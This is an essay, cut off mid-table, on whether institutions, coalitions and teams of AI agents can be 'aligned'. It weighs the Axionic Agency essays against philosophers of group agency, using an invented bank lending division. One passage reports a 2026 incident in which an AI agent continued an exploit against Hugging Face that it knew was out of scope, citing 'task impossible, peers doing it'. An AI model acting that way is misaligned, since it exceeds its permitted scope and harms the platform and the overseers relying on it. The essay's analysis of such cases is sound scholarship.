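# Whether a Coalition or Institution Can Be Aligned

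## What it means to align a system, and where collectives come in

Aligning a system means making its behavior fit some standard, such as a written specification or the intentions of the people it works for. This use of the term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where the system is usually a single model. People also ask whether a company, a government department or a team of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) is aligned, but what that means is much less clear. According to one argument, the question has no good meaning. On this view, only an agent that can understand, endorse and revise its actions can be aligned or misaligned, and a large institution is not such an agent because its point of view is scattered among many members. If that is right, people trying to align an institution have no definite goal and would do better to pursue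 something else, such as good rules or fair procedures.

### Bearer and standard

Alignment is a relation between two things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) reduces it to two questions that anyone who uses the term has to answer: what must fit, and what must it fit? The first is the bearer and the second is the standard. "This model is aligned" is incomplete without a standard, much as "Leeds is north" is incomplete without "of London".

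Researchers disagree about what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with. Some of those surveyed by Jha and colleagues want a model's measurable behaviour on a task to match what its developers intend. Others want an AI system in its real social setting to meet an outside norm, such as not deepening inequality. Researchers who fear that AI will seize control care most about what a very capable future system would optimise for. These aims can conflict. For example, someone worried about misinformation would welcome training a model to make fewer false statements, but someone worried about a takeover may object that the training also makes the model more capable.

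According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the many definitions of alignment in the literature are not all compatible, and current research mostly works with "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Anything that behaves can be aligned in this sense. In a narrower usage, a system is aligned if it is *trying* to do what it is supposed to do, even when it gets things wrong, which requires it to have motives. Much of the dispute about institutions depends on which usage one starts from, because a bank plainly behaves, but it is harder to say whether it tries to do anything.

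The most familiar standard for alignment is the intention of a principal, the person or group on whose behalf the system acts. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, imagine a developer who wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias and therefore leaves race out of the training data. The program uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its choices are still biased.

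A written specification lets people judge a system against a text instead of against what somebody has in mind. OpenAI publishes one for its models, the Model Spec, and a model that tells users what it thinks they want to hear departs from it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text. Because the text is public, outsiders can look for themselves at where the models depart from it.

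A third, wider standard is people's interests, including those of people who may have no say over the system. Korinek and Balwit use "direct alignment" for a fit with the operator's goals and "social alignment" for a fit with the goals of society, counting everyone the system affects. A system can have direct alignment without social alignment. Their example is a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network, as its operator wants, but sharply increases political polarisation.

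In practice the standards overlap. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the specification around underlying values because models need to understand human intentions to judge well in situations their instructions do not cover. Following a written standard can therefore require understanding the intentions it was meant to specify.

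A target for alignment is well defined when it consists of a definite entity and a standard that settles, at least in principle, whether that entity is aligned. A target can be well defined even if no one can check whether the entity meets the standard. Similarly, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary computer program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, yet each program either has the property or lacks it.

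An alignment target fails if people can change its standard afterward to suit the outcome. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that unless people fix the relevant intention beforehand, they can call almost any harm "unintended" and therefore a case of misalignment. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its makers would reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers later did severe damage to society, a standard based on eventual consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect, and nobody could say how many years to wait before judging it. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges conduct by what a person could have known at the time.

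Human values are hard to fix in advance as a standard. People disagree about what the target should be. Even where they agree, their behaviour is poor evidence of what they want, and their wants change, sometimes because of the system being assessed. Großmann concludes that alignment with human intentions or values is not well defined. That seems right for human values at large, but it is less persuasive for narrower standards. Großmann accepts that some of these can be stated explicitly, such as a list of actions an agent may take. These difficulties also have little to do with size, since they would arise even for a single assistant working for one person with vague and changeable wishes. If collectives pose a special problem for alignment, most of it must come from the bearer, the system being aligned, rather than from the standard.

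### Where a collective can appear

A collective here is any set of people, AI agents or both whose joint activity has effects that no member produces alone. It can have different roles in an alignment relation.

Suppose a city council buys an AI system to allocate school places. The principal is a collective, but the bearer, the thing to be aligned, is a single system. The difficulty is deciding whose wishes the system should serve when councillors and parents disagree, which is a problem about combining values. Now suppose one programmer sets several AI agents to write and test a piece of software, each with its own role. The principal is one person and the bearer is a team. In a public health service, both are collectives. The principal is a whole population, and the bearer consists of thousands of staff and a growing amount of software. Whether a collective can be aligned is a question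 about bearers, so it arises for the programmer's team and the health service but not for the school allocation system.

The question already arises with teams of AI agents. Großmann cites the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR classed the attack as a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". It is not obvious from this remark whether the fault lay in that agent or in the group around it.

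Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort these arrangements by whether one or many human stakeholders delegate to one or many AI systems. They expect an arrangement with one stakeholder and one system to be short-lived if the system is powerful, because outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it.

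Counting stakeholders and AI systems is not straightforward. Critch and Krueger let an institution count as one stakeholder if it is so well organised that an AI system can model it as a single human, but they do not settle when that condition is met. They also let the same machines count as several interacting systems for one purpose and one composite system for another. Their scheme treats humans as the stakeholders and machines as what is to be aligned, so it has no category for a firm in which clerks and AI agents work through the same files and both are part of what is to be aligned.

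Mixed systems of this kind may turn out to be the norm. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, argues that influential AI systems will be composites. The effects that matter come from a language model's training, prompts, plug-ins, interface and users' habits together, so a test of the model alone would miss them. Yet Grietzer hesitates to add an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one, because the phrase suggests that designing a good institution means getting people to carry out a goal someone has already chosen.

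Other researchers apply the idea of alignment much more broadly. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, covers work that treats AI-assisted institutions, markets and even cultures as things that could be aligned. The field is small, with the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers by the entry's estimate, but the claim that general AI may emerge from many cooperating systems makes it more important than its size suggests.

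### Kinds of collective

A culture and a bank are very different candidates for alignment. Collectives differ in whether their members share a goal, whether they have a rule for making decisions as a group, and whether they continue when members leave.

| Kind | Shared goal | Rule for joint decisions | Continuity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | None, or a passing one | None | Ends when people disperse | Passengers leaving a station |
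| Market | None | Rules for trading, none for deciding as a body | Lasts while traders come and go | The trade in used cars |
| Coalition | Limited to what the members have agreed; each keeps its own goals | Whatever the terms provide, often each member's consent | Lasts while the terms suit the members | Parties that govern together |
| Organisation | Yes | Roles and lines of authority | Anything from an hour to centuries | A firm; a team of AI agents with one task |
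| Institution | Often an official purpose, which members need not share | Standing rules with enforcement | Outlives its occupants | A court system; a central bank |

The rows overlap. An old firm is an organisation, and it is also an institution because its rules and roles outlast the people in them. AI agents that one user brings together for an afternoon form an organisation but not an institution. A coalition that hires a secretariat and writes a constitution is starting to become something other than a coalition.

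The differences affect which standards can apply. Shoppers in a panic can empty a town's shelves, and this serves the town badly. It would be odd to say that the crowd failed to do as its principal intended, since it had no principal and no way of taking an instruction. Much the same is true of a market. Lawmakers can steer one through taxes or property law, but nobody in it can receive an order on behalf of the whole. An organisation has someone who can receive an order, and ways of passing it on.

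Korinek and Balwit go further and call organisations and governments agents. They use the word for anything usefully described as pursuing goals, such as a business that seeks profit or a university that advances research. They admit that the definition is shallow. Because it requires so little, institutions easily qualify as things that could be aligned, but it gives no reason to reject the view that only something that understands what it does can be aligned. Philosophers of group agency require more, including beliefs and goals that belong to the group itself.

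### An invented case: the lending division

In this invented example, a bank has a lending division of managers, clerks and AI agents. Under the board's written policy, the division must make sound loans, answer quickly, and give equal treatment to applicants who are equally likely to repay. One AI agent gathers each applicant's financial records and another estimates the risk of default. Clerks chase missing documents and approve the straightforward files. To keep answers quick, the managers have set a limit of ten working days, after which an unfinished file is closed as a refusal.

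Applicants who moved to the country as adults have some of their records abroad. The first AI agent correctly marks their files incomplete. The second has less information to use, so it reports a less certain estimate, as it should, and uncertain files go back to the clerks. The clerks have more work than time and handle complete files first, so many of the newcomers' files reach their time limit undecided. Among applicants who would have repaid, the division approves 80% of those with local records and 55% of newcomers. No manager, clerk or AI agent intends this result, and nobody's instructions mention where an applicant comes from.

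Experiments with AI agents give the case some support. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) reports experiments in which teams of three language models judged from personal profiles whether someone would default on a loan or earned more than $50,000 a year. The models discussed each profile for up to five rounds. In one team working on the income task, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points for each model alone and more than 13 points for the team. Another team had a smaller gap than any of its members had alone.

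Across all 20 teams, this gap typically shrank slightly, by 3 per cent on the income task and 8 per cent on the credit task, but on some measures of bias the worst cases were about ten times as biased as a member working alone. The experiment therefore shows that the members' scores are a poor guide to the group's, but not that groups are less fair than their members. Every model in these examples was also biased to begin with, whereas in the invented division the result comes from steps that each look innocent.

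In the résumé-screening example, one program departed from one developer's intention. It is harder to say what is misaligned in the lending division, because each member follows its own instructions. The ten-day limit is an obvious candidate, but a limit does nothing by itself, and the same limit might harm nobody if there were twice as many clerks. Perhaps the division as a whole is misaligned. The standard is clear, since its approvals breach a written policy that the board fixed in advance. But it is unclear what the division is, apart from its members and their rules, and whether it includes the managers, who would then be both part of the bearer and principals to the AI agents. One could also reply that nothing here is misaligned, and that calling the division misaligned adds nothing to saying that its approvals are unfair and somebody ought to correct them.

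## The argument that only a reflective agent can be aligned

The Axionic Agency essays, published online between December 2025 and February 2026, give a reason to think that "misaligned" is the wrong word for something like the lending division. They are mainly about what makes an AI system an agent, and their claim about collectives follows from that. The essays have no byline, but *The Axionic Commitments — Notes* records that the project's technical papers credit David McFadzean and the language model ChatGPT 5.2. The fullest statement of the argument about collectives is in *Sequence 12* (2026), one of the summaries that AI agents wrote for the *Axio Archive Study* (2026), so its wording is secondhand.

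### The argument in three steps

1. Only an agent able to understand, endorse and revise its actions can be aligned or misaligned.
2. Past some size, a coalition has no internal perspective, meaning no single point of view from which it could weigh its reasons and treat its actions as its own.
3. So alignment has no well-defined referent in such a coalition. There is nothing there for the word to be true or false of.

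The argument's first premise is that only a reflective agent can be aligned. If that is true, and if a coalition without an internal perspective cannot understand, endorse or revise anything, then such a coalition cannot be aligned.

That conclusion is stronger than the claim that large institutions are badly aligned, or that nobody can tell whether they are. A very large coalition would be neither aligned nor misaligned, just as a river is neither honest nor dishonest, although the coalition's members still could be. The practical advice also differs. Someone who thinks a ministry is misaligned will probably want more oversight of it, but *Sequence 12* argues that more oversight and central control would make things worse. It recommends groups small enough that members share context, can trace how decisions were made, can take authority back and can leave.

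The first premise relies on a demanding idea of agency. *Axionic Alignment — An Interlude* (2025) lists three capacities. An agent has a lasting model of itself that ties its choices together over time. It represents possible futures as ones it could bring about. It can also notice that its preferences are incoherent and change how it forms them. Anything that lacks this structure is a "process", however intelligent it is. *Axionic AGI Alignment* (2025) puts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, in this class, along with bots that trade shares at high speed. These systems work out the consequences of different actions but don't treat the possible futures as their own.

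The project began under the name Axionic Alignment, and *Axionic Agency — Interlude III* (2025) explains why the name changed. The project originally asked what keeps an agent's values in place when it can rewrite itself. It concluded that nothing does, because a goal has meaning only relative to an agent's picture of the world, and that picture changes as the agent learns. The conditions for being an agent, however, could stay fixed. The project then redefined alignment as a relation between an agent and whoever gives it authority. *The Axionic Alignment Sequence* (2025) says that where there is no intact agent, talk of alignment has "no invariant referent".

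So the project gets its first premise largely by definition. *The Axionic Commitments — Notes* acknowledges that someone who rejects the starting assumptions stands outside the framework and has not refuted it. *An Interlude* also describes the arguments as verbal sketches of proofs. A reader who thinks of alignment as a fit between a bearer and a standard therefore has little reason to accept the premise without support from elsewhere.

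### Misalignment, agency collapse and "Leviathan"

In the essays' terms, a misaligned agent is coherent but pursues goals that other people don't want it to. In an "agency collapse", a system keeps acting after it has lost the coherence that made its actions its own. According to *Alignment After Agency*, most alignment research is about misalignment, while the Axionic project is about agency collapse.

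A loan officer who turns newcomers away because she prefers to lend to people like herself has a goal and pursues it competently. Her managers can argue with her, retrain her or dismiss her. In the invented lending division, nobody set out to refuse newcomers, so there is no goal to argue against. On the essays' account, the officer would be misaligned, but the division would not be if it is too large to have a point of view. "Collapse" also fits the division badly, since it may never have been an agent. *Axionic Agency Lab* (2025) describes a system that fails the conditions as "undefined as an agent", which covers both systems that stopped being agents and systems that never were.

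The usual remedy for misalignment is to change the agent's goals. For collapse, *Alignment After Agency* proposes a different remedy, borrowed from fault-tolerant engineering. The wider system should detect when an agent is losing coherence, remove its power to act whether or not it consents, and restore that power if it recovers. The paper puts shaping the agent's values last, after making failures visible and limiting authority to systems in coherent control of what they do.

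This contrast is useful, but the project applies it too broadly. *Structural Alignment II — Notes* quotes a claim that catastrophes come mainly from failures of coherence, yet the examples include systems that deceive people or outsource harm while remaining "internally consistent". A system that consistently deceives people to achieve its goals seems plainly misaligned. Tobacco companies, for example, kept a steady purpose through the decades in which they hid evidence that smoking causes cancer.

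The essays use the word "Leviathan" for a large collective that acts without an internal perspective. This is almost the opposite of what Thomas Hobbes meant by it in 1651, which was a state in which a multitude becomes one person by authorising a sovereign to act for everybody. *Axionic Glossary — Notes* defines a Leviathan as a large structure that still has effects in the world but can no longer evaluate what it does. The definition doesn't require cruelty or a dictator, and an ordinary benefits office might qualify.

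*Sequence 12* describes how a Leviathan forms. A small coalition strengthens its members' agency because they share work and catch one another's errors. As it grows, it relies more on standard forms and fixed procedures, and people do less of the interpreting of each case. The procedures then produce decisions that no one has weighed. *Coalitional Robustness in the Quantum Branching Universe* adds that a Leviathan is not a reflective agent on a larger scale, because it cannot revise its basic structure without destabilising itself and so survives by suppressing dissent and correction. Whether large institutions develop this way is a factual question, and the answer would not settle whether only a reflective agent can be aligned.

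*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues that when decisions spread across many models and organisations, responsibility becomes diffuse and regulators no longer have a clear target. On this account, policy then shifts from correcting particular mistakes to broad, coercive containment.

Two other essays in the project reject talk of collectives for a different reason. *The National Interest Fallacy* (2026) denies that nations have interests, since only people do, and warns that politicians who invoke the national interest are quietly favouring some people over others. *Against Civilizational Optimization* (2025) calls it a category error to treat civilisation as something to optimise, because any total score can be improved by sacrificing people who never agreed to it. Both objections mainly concern the standard: whose interests count and who may add them up. They would apply to a village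 as well as to an empire, so they do not support the claim that a large collective cannot be the bearer.

The essays also disagree about whether agency comes in degrees. *An Interlude* calls it "a sharp architectural type" and denies that it is a spectrum, while the glossary calls it scalar. *Coalitional Robustness* combines the two by setting a minimum level of agency below which an entity is only a process. If agency fades gradually as a coalition grows, then by premise 1 the question of alignment should gradually become less clear. The claim that the question has no referent past some size therefore requires a threshold and a reason for putting it there.

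### Understanding, endorsing and revising

The first premise combines three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. To understand an action in the relevant sense, an agent must represent what it is doing and what the standard requires well enough to notice when the two differ. A clerk who knows that a file closes on the tenth day understands the procedure, but would understand much more by also seeing that closing it will turn away someone who would have repaid, which the policy is meant to prevent.

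Endorsing a motive takes more than having it and acting on it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished desires to do something from desires about one's own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want the craving not to move him to act. Frankfurt called a desire about which desire should lead to action a second-order volition, and thought that only creatures with such volitions are persons. The unwilling addict has one but acts on the craving anyway. Another addict might feel the same craving and have no view about whether it should move him to act. Frankfurt called such a creature a "wanton", and included animals and very young children. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants without caring which of its wants it acts on.

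Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and that its higher position does not explain why it counts as what the whole person wants. Christine Korsgaard's account in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) suggests an answer. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by consulting their conception of who they are, such as a parent or a doctor, and endorse the impulse if acting on it fits that conception. On either account, reflective endorsement requires an agent to represent its own motives and to have a view of them that can affect what it does.

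Frankfurt wanted to know what makes someone a person with free will, and Korsgaard wanted to know where moral obligations get their authority. Neither was writing about alignment. Their work gives "endorse" a precise meaning, but it does not show that something must endorse a standard to fit it.

Revision means making a lasting change to one's conduct because of what one has concluded. A thermostat does not revise its own setting when an engineer changes it. An unwilling addict understands and disapproves of his addictive behaviour but cannot revise it. The premise must therefore require a general ability to revise, not control over every act. Otherwise it would imply that nobody's addictive behaviour can be misaligned with anything.

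In experiments on similar abilities, described in *Sequence 12*, the Axionic project removed components from an artificial system one at a time to see which ones agency depended on. Without meaningful content in its deliberations, the system could not tell a serious conflict from a trivial one, even though the formal structure of its reasoning was intact. When it could no longer update its commitments, it was orderly at first and then settled into a fixed policy. When revisions did not carry over from one context to the next, it was coherent within each situation but not across them. When reasons no longer constrained its choices, it followed rules without choosing anything for a reason. The project concluded that all four components are necessary for agency. That may be right, but a system that has settled into a fixed policy could still be following exactly the policy its makers wanted.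 The tests examined what agency requires, so they don't settle whether only agents can be aligned.

### A thermostat, an obedient tool and a hypocrite

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it works, the room stays at 20. If its sensor reads three degrees too high, the room stays at 17. The first premise implies that the thermostat is neither aligned nor misaligned in either case, even though it has a standard set in advance and there is a fact about whether it meets that standard. Many people would accept this because the words sound too grand for a thermostat, and would call it "working" or "faulty" instead. But if "faulty" is acceptable and "misaligned" is not, the premise has so far only restricted how we use a word.

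The restriction is a bigger problem for powerful tools. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* reviews a model by the engineer Eric Drexler, Comprehensive AI Services, in which superintelligence might consist of many narrow services, none of them a general agent. One such service could design drugs on request and endorse nothing. Its users would badly need to know whether it designs what they asked for or something that merely scores well on their tests. Alignment researchers usually ask this question, but under the premise they could not call it a question about alignment.

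The same goes for systems in use now. *Axionic Agency FAQ* denies that current language models have the structure agency requires, which puts nearly everything alignment researchers study outside the scope of alignment. The FAQ does not keep to this restriction, since it warns that non-reflective systems can be "deceptively aligned", meaning that they behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. It is hard to describe this danger without saying, in some form, that a system which endorses nothing is failing to fit what people wanted from it, even if a defender could call the FAQ's wording loose.

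A loan officer might despise newcomers and treat them fairly only because auditors check the files. He understands the policy and could revise his conduct, but he does not endorse what he does. If the premise requires only the *ability* to endorse, he meets the requirement, and the premise doesn't settle whether he is aligned. If it requires actual endorsement, he is neither aligned nor misaligned. That is absurd, because he is exactly the sort of person we would call misaligned. The premise is therefore more plausible when it is about ability.

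The hypocrite shows that a record of good behaviour can mislead, because he will start refusing newcomers once the auditors stop coming. But that is still a fact about his behaviour, and he already fails a standard that covers what he would do if nobody checked. If he would instead treat newcomers fairly in every possible situation, watched or not, his contempt might still be a moral fault, but the newcomers could rely on him completely.

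### The case from new situations

A better argument for the premise than any of these cases is that every written standard is finite, and situations keep arising that its writers did not foresee. To keep following the standard in those situations, an agent has to know the standard's purpose. Suppose a cyberattack shuts the country's credit registry for a month. Every file in the lending division becomes incomplete, and the rule is to refuse any file still incomplete after ten working days. A clerk who understands the policy would pause the deadline, but a process that only applies the rule would refuse every applicant.

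OpenAI's decision to reorganise its specification around underlying values rests on much the same idea. The Axionic essays apply a version of it to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips because somebody told it to make them. *Sequence 12* argues that such a machine is impossible if it is reflective, since an agent that knows why people wanted paperclips will also know when the instruction no longer applies. But an agent could know this without caring about it, just as a fraudster often understands what a tax rule is for.

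An agent therefore needs some motive to serve a standard's purpose as well as a grasp of that purpose. Guide dogs suggest that the agent need not have reflected on this motive and approved it. Trainers teach them to disobey a command to step forward when a car is coming, and a good dog does this at crossings it has never seen. The dog extends the standard, which is the handler's safety, to a case that the command did not fit. Frankfurt would class the dog as a wanton. *An Interlude* likewise distinguishes animals from sovereign agents, so on its account the dog's refusal could not count as alignment with its handler. That seems a poor result for a theory of alignment. A harder standard would require far more understanding than a dog has, but one can imagine a highly intelligent wanton whose only desire is to do what its principal intends, and which could interpret its instructions as well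 as any lawyer.

A system that can interpret instructions in this way may also depart from them. *A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment*, an essay that the forum LessWrong rejected as machine-assisted, uses driving as its example. A competent driver follows a route but keeps checking that it is still safe. The essay argues that a system able to make this check can also apply it to its instructions, and so can refuse them.

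A more basic problem with the case from new situations is that it shows, at most, that a process without understanding will eventually go wrong. When the lending rule refuses the whole country, we would naturally say that it no longer fits the bank's policy. But if the rule can stop fitting the policy, it can be misaligned, which the premise denied. The argument still gives a good reason to want understanding in whatever one hopes to align.

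### Judging behaviour alone

One objection is that people can check whether something's behaviour meets a standard without asking what it approves of. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* quotes a definition by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad or catastrophic. Apart from the word "agent", nothing in the definition requires reflection. Similarly, developers already score models against written specifications.

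The Axionic reply is that behaviour cannot settle the matter. *Axions as a Type of Agency* (2025) defines an "axion" as a reflective agent for which changes that would destroy its own agency are not available as choices. Two systems may behave identically even if only one is an axion, because they differ in how they could change themselves. *Interlude III* adds that without stable agency, talk of alignment amounts only to surface tests of behaviour.

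If the two systems would behave differently when offered a chance to rewrite themselves, a standard for behaviour can cover that case like any other. If the difference between them would never affect their behaviour in any circumstance, the people who live with them have no reason, as far as alignment goes, to prefer one to the other.

The reply is much stronger as a point about evidence. Nobody can observe a system in every circumstance, so anyone who relies on it has to predict how it will behave, and its reasons and motives may be a better guide than its record. A bank would learn more from the hypocrite's private letters than from another year of audited files. But the difficulty of finding out whether a system is aligned does not make the question meaningless.

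### Economies, cultures and states

Some researchers use "aligned" to describe things that nobody considers reflective agents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes economies, cultures and states as more or less aligned with human interests. Part of this alignment comes from deliberate control, such as when people vote or choose what to buy, and part comes from these systems' dependence on people. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes, work and military service has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI systems take over the work, the thinking and eventually the fighting, the state can manage without its citizens and loses a reason to serve them. Political scientists have long made a similar point about governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes.

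The process doesn't require an AI to seize power suddenly. It could also reinforce itself, because whoever has economic power can influence politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn that people could permanently lose their influence over all three.

None of this requires an economy or a state to endorse anything. A state that needs its taxpayers will tend to look after them whether or not it has an internal perspective, and this tendency can weaken without any change in what the state endorses.

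A defender of the premise could answer that usage proves little, because people also call markets nervous. On this view, "the state is misaligned" is shorthand for "people have lost influence over what the state does", and the longer sentence is clearer. *The National Interest Fallacy* gives another reason for caution, since treating a state as one agent can hide which people the state serves.

The translation still refers to a state and compares its conduct with what people need from it, which is what the defender needs to remove. The danger of hiding who benefits is also smaller than it looks, because the interests in *Gradual Disempowerment* belong to human beings, and the state only fits or fails to fit them. The defender's objection about vagueness is stronger. It is hard to say where a culture begins and ends, and "human interests" is a very loose standard. A tax authority with a published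 charter is a much better-defined target than a culture. But this difference has nothing to do with reflection, since it may be that neither is a reflective agent.

### Divided people

The premise may also exclude humans, even though it is modeled on them. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, point out that alignment researchers tend to picture an AI system and a human with settled wishes, although real people are in conflict with themselves. For example, someone might want to scroll through a social network at midnight and also want to be a person who goes to bed. An AI system trying to serve this person has to decide which wish to serve, or whether to help the person reconcile them.

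In that essay the divided human is the principal, so the division is a problem for the standard. It becomes an objection to the premise when the human is the one being aligned. Employers, courts and friends all judge people against standards, though those people have mixed motives that no single point of view fully controls. Hardly anyone can be aligned if that requires a unified perspective. But if a patchy and occasional ability to weigh one's reasons is enough, then disagreement among a collective's members is no longer enough on its own for the premise to exclude it.

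Korsgaard defends the unity of individuals in *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she treats it as something a person achieves by deliberating and acting on principle. A person can therefore have conflicting desires and still be able to resolve them. Someone who wants both to sleep and to keep scrolling at midnight has one body, which will either go to bed or not, so they have to settle the conflict somehow. But Korsgaard explains this kind of unity with Plato's comparison between a soul and a city, in which a constitution lets many parts act as one. Someone who uses her account to defend the unity of persons can hardly assume that no city could be unified in the same way.

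The Axionic essays also make allowances for individuals who cannot reflect. *An Interlude* counts a person who is asleep or in a coma as still an agent, because the underlying structure persists, and it protects infants because they are developing towards that structure. These verdicts are sensible, but they imply that a bearer need not be exercising its reflective abilities at the time, and one would then have to explain why a parliament in recess is different. *Interlude III* concludes that an agent cannot always be aligned with itself, because "me" no longer refers to one thing if the agent can copy itself. That case is remote from ordinary human life, but the result is strange for a project that makes coherent agency the foundation of alignment.

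The objection does not refute the premise, because people are much more unified than most committees, and a defender can set the required level of unity between the two. But the defender then gives up the clean contrast between agents and processes and has to judge whether each collective is unified enough.

### Being aligned, staying aligned and being responsible

Much of the premise's appeal comes from conflating three properties. A bearer is *aligned* if its conduct fits the standard in the situations the standard covers. It is *stably aligned* if this fit would survive changes in its circumstances, incentives and internal workings. It is *responsible* if people can fairly ask it to answer for its conduct and blame it when the answer is bad.

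| Bearer | Aligned? | Stably aligned? | Responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | Yes | Only while its parts last and the setting suits the owner | No |
| Obedient tool that endorses nothing | Yes, if it does what its users intend | Only as far as its understanding reaches, and while nobody tampers with it | No |
| Hypocrite with auditors | Yes, if the standard covers only audited conduct | No | Yes |
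| Officer who understands the policy and approves of it | Yes, if she also carries it out well | More likely than the others | Yes |

Reflection has little to do with the first of these, since the thermostat, the tool and the hypocrite can all fit a standard or fail to fit it. One can still use "aligned" only for reflective agents, as the Axionic project does, but then one needs another word for what others were asking about.

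The premise has a point about stability. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that a highly capable mind keeps gaining knowledge through deep changes to itself, and that none of its properties will survive those changes unless something preserves them. An agent that approves of its own standard has a reason to preserve it when it changes. This is the best case for endorsement in particular. The guide dog can extend a standard without endorsing it, but if it could choose to lose its training, it would have no view about whether to keep it.

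Even so, endorsement is neither the only source of stability nor a guarantee of it. The hypocrite stays fair as long as the auditors come, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states served their citizens partly because they needed them. Outside incentives like these can last for centuries. An agent's endorsement can change on reflection, and it can also entrench a bad standard. *Interlude III* accepts that a coherent agent with destructive masters would consistently do destructive things.

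The premise is most convincing when applied to responsibility. It makes no sense to blame a thermostat for a cold room, but people rightly blame the hypocrite because he understood what he was doing and could have reconsidered it. But Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who cannot stop taking the drug but is glad to be moved by the craving, and he thought that this addict may be responsible for taking it. If he was right, endorsing an action can matter more for responsibility than being able to revise it.

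The three-step argument reaches a weaker conclusion once its premise is narrowed to what its support justifies. Even if a large coalition has no internal perspective, it could still be misaligned, as the lending division is if its approvals breach the board's policy. But it would have no point of view of its own from which to notice and correct the breach, so any lasting correction would have to come from its members, its rules or people outside it. The blame would also have to fall on someone else, perhaps the managers who set the ten-day limit and never checked who was refused because of it.

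## When a group counts as one agent

The lending division could breach the board's policy without being an agent. If it is an agent, one can also ask what it believes about newcomers, what it is trying to achieve, and whether changing its goals would solve the problem. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have beliefs and goals of its own, so they also disagree about what is misaligned when someone calls a bank misaligned.

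### French's internal decision structures

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can act intentionally because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart that gives people authority over different matters and rules that determine which decisions count as the company's. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), French thought such a structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision, so one event can have two correct descriptions.

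Suppose a bank's credit director signs a memo that raises the minimum income for a mortgage. The bank's organization chart gives the director authority over lending terms, and its rules treat a signed memo as a change of policy, so the director's signing also counts as the bank raising its requirement. The director and the bank may have different reasons. The director may want to impress the board, while the bank's reason, recorded in the memo, is that too many borrowers default. If a clerk forged the memo, the forgery would not count as an act of the bank.

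This makes the bearer fairly definite, since it includes whatever passes through the structure. This approach works better for policies than for side effects. The ten-day limit in the lending division is the bank's own decision, because authorized managers set it. The bank also caused the lower approval rate for newcomers, but did not intend it, since nobody decided on it.

Manuel Velasquez objected that a company's actions always originate in its members, who carry them out with their own minds and bodies. He later distinguished intrinsic intentions, which exist in a conscious mind, from "as-if" intentions. People might speak as if a company had intentions because it behaves rather like a person, or the law might instruct them to treat it that way. Velasquez thought the company has no real intentions in either case.

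The objection exposes a gap in French's account, because rules can assign an act to almost anything. Maritime law, for instance, lets a creditor sue a ship, but nobody concludes that the ship broke a promise. To count as an agent, a company needs more than rules that assign acts to it.

### Representations, motivations and action

Christian List and Philip Pettit look for the missing element in how a group functions. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) is the best-known defence of group agents. List (2021) treats corporations, courts and states as goal-directed agents. Fourie reports that List's definition requires an agent to have representations of how things are, representations of how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. A robot that detects a bottle on its side and stands it up has all three in a simple form.

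Pauer-Studer (2014) calls this account functionalist, because whether something is an agent depends on how it turns representations and motivations into actions, not on what it is made of. A bank's official findings could serve as its representations and its adopted aims as its motivations, and its staff and software could act on them.

Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), answers the worry that a company has no mind to hold intentions by pointing out that nothing about brain tissue seems inherently mental either. But he admits that groups are unusual agents. They have no senses or memory apart from their members'. They form yes-or-no judgments instead of degrees of belief, and only about the narrow range of matters relevant to their purpose.

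An agent's representations must also fit together. If it believes that a borrower has lost her job and that people without jobs cannot repay, it should conclude that she cannot repay or give up one of those beliefs. Pettit calls this rational unity. A group without it would act on one judgment and later on a contradictory one. Voting by members, the obvious way to form a group's judgments, does not reliably produce rational unity.

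### The loan committee

Suppose the bank sends its largest loan applications to a committee of three. The policy is to approve a loan if and only if the applicant's income is sufficient and the collateral is sound. The members vote as follows on one application.

| Member | Is the income sufficient? | Is the collateral sound? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
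| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

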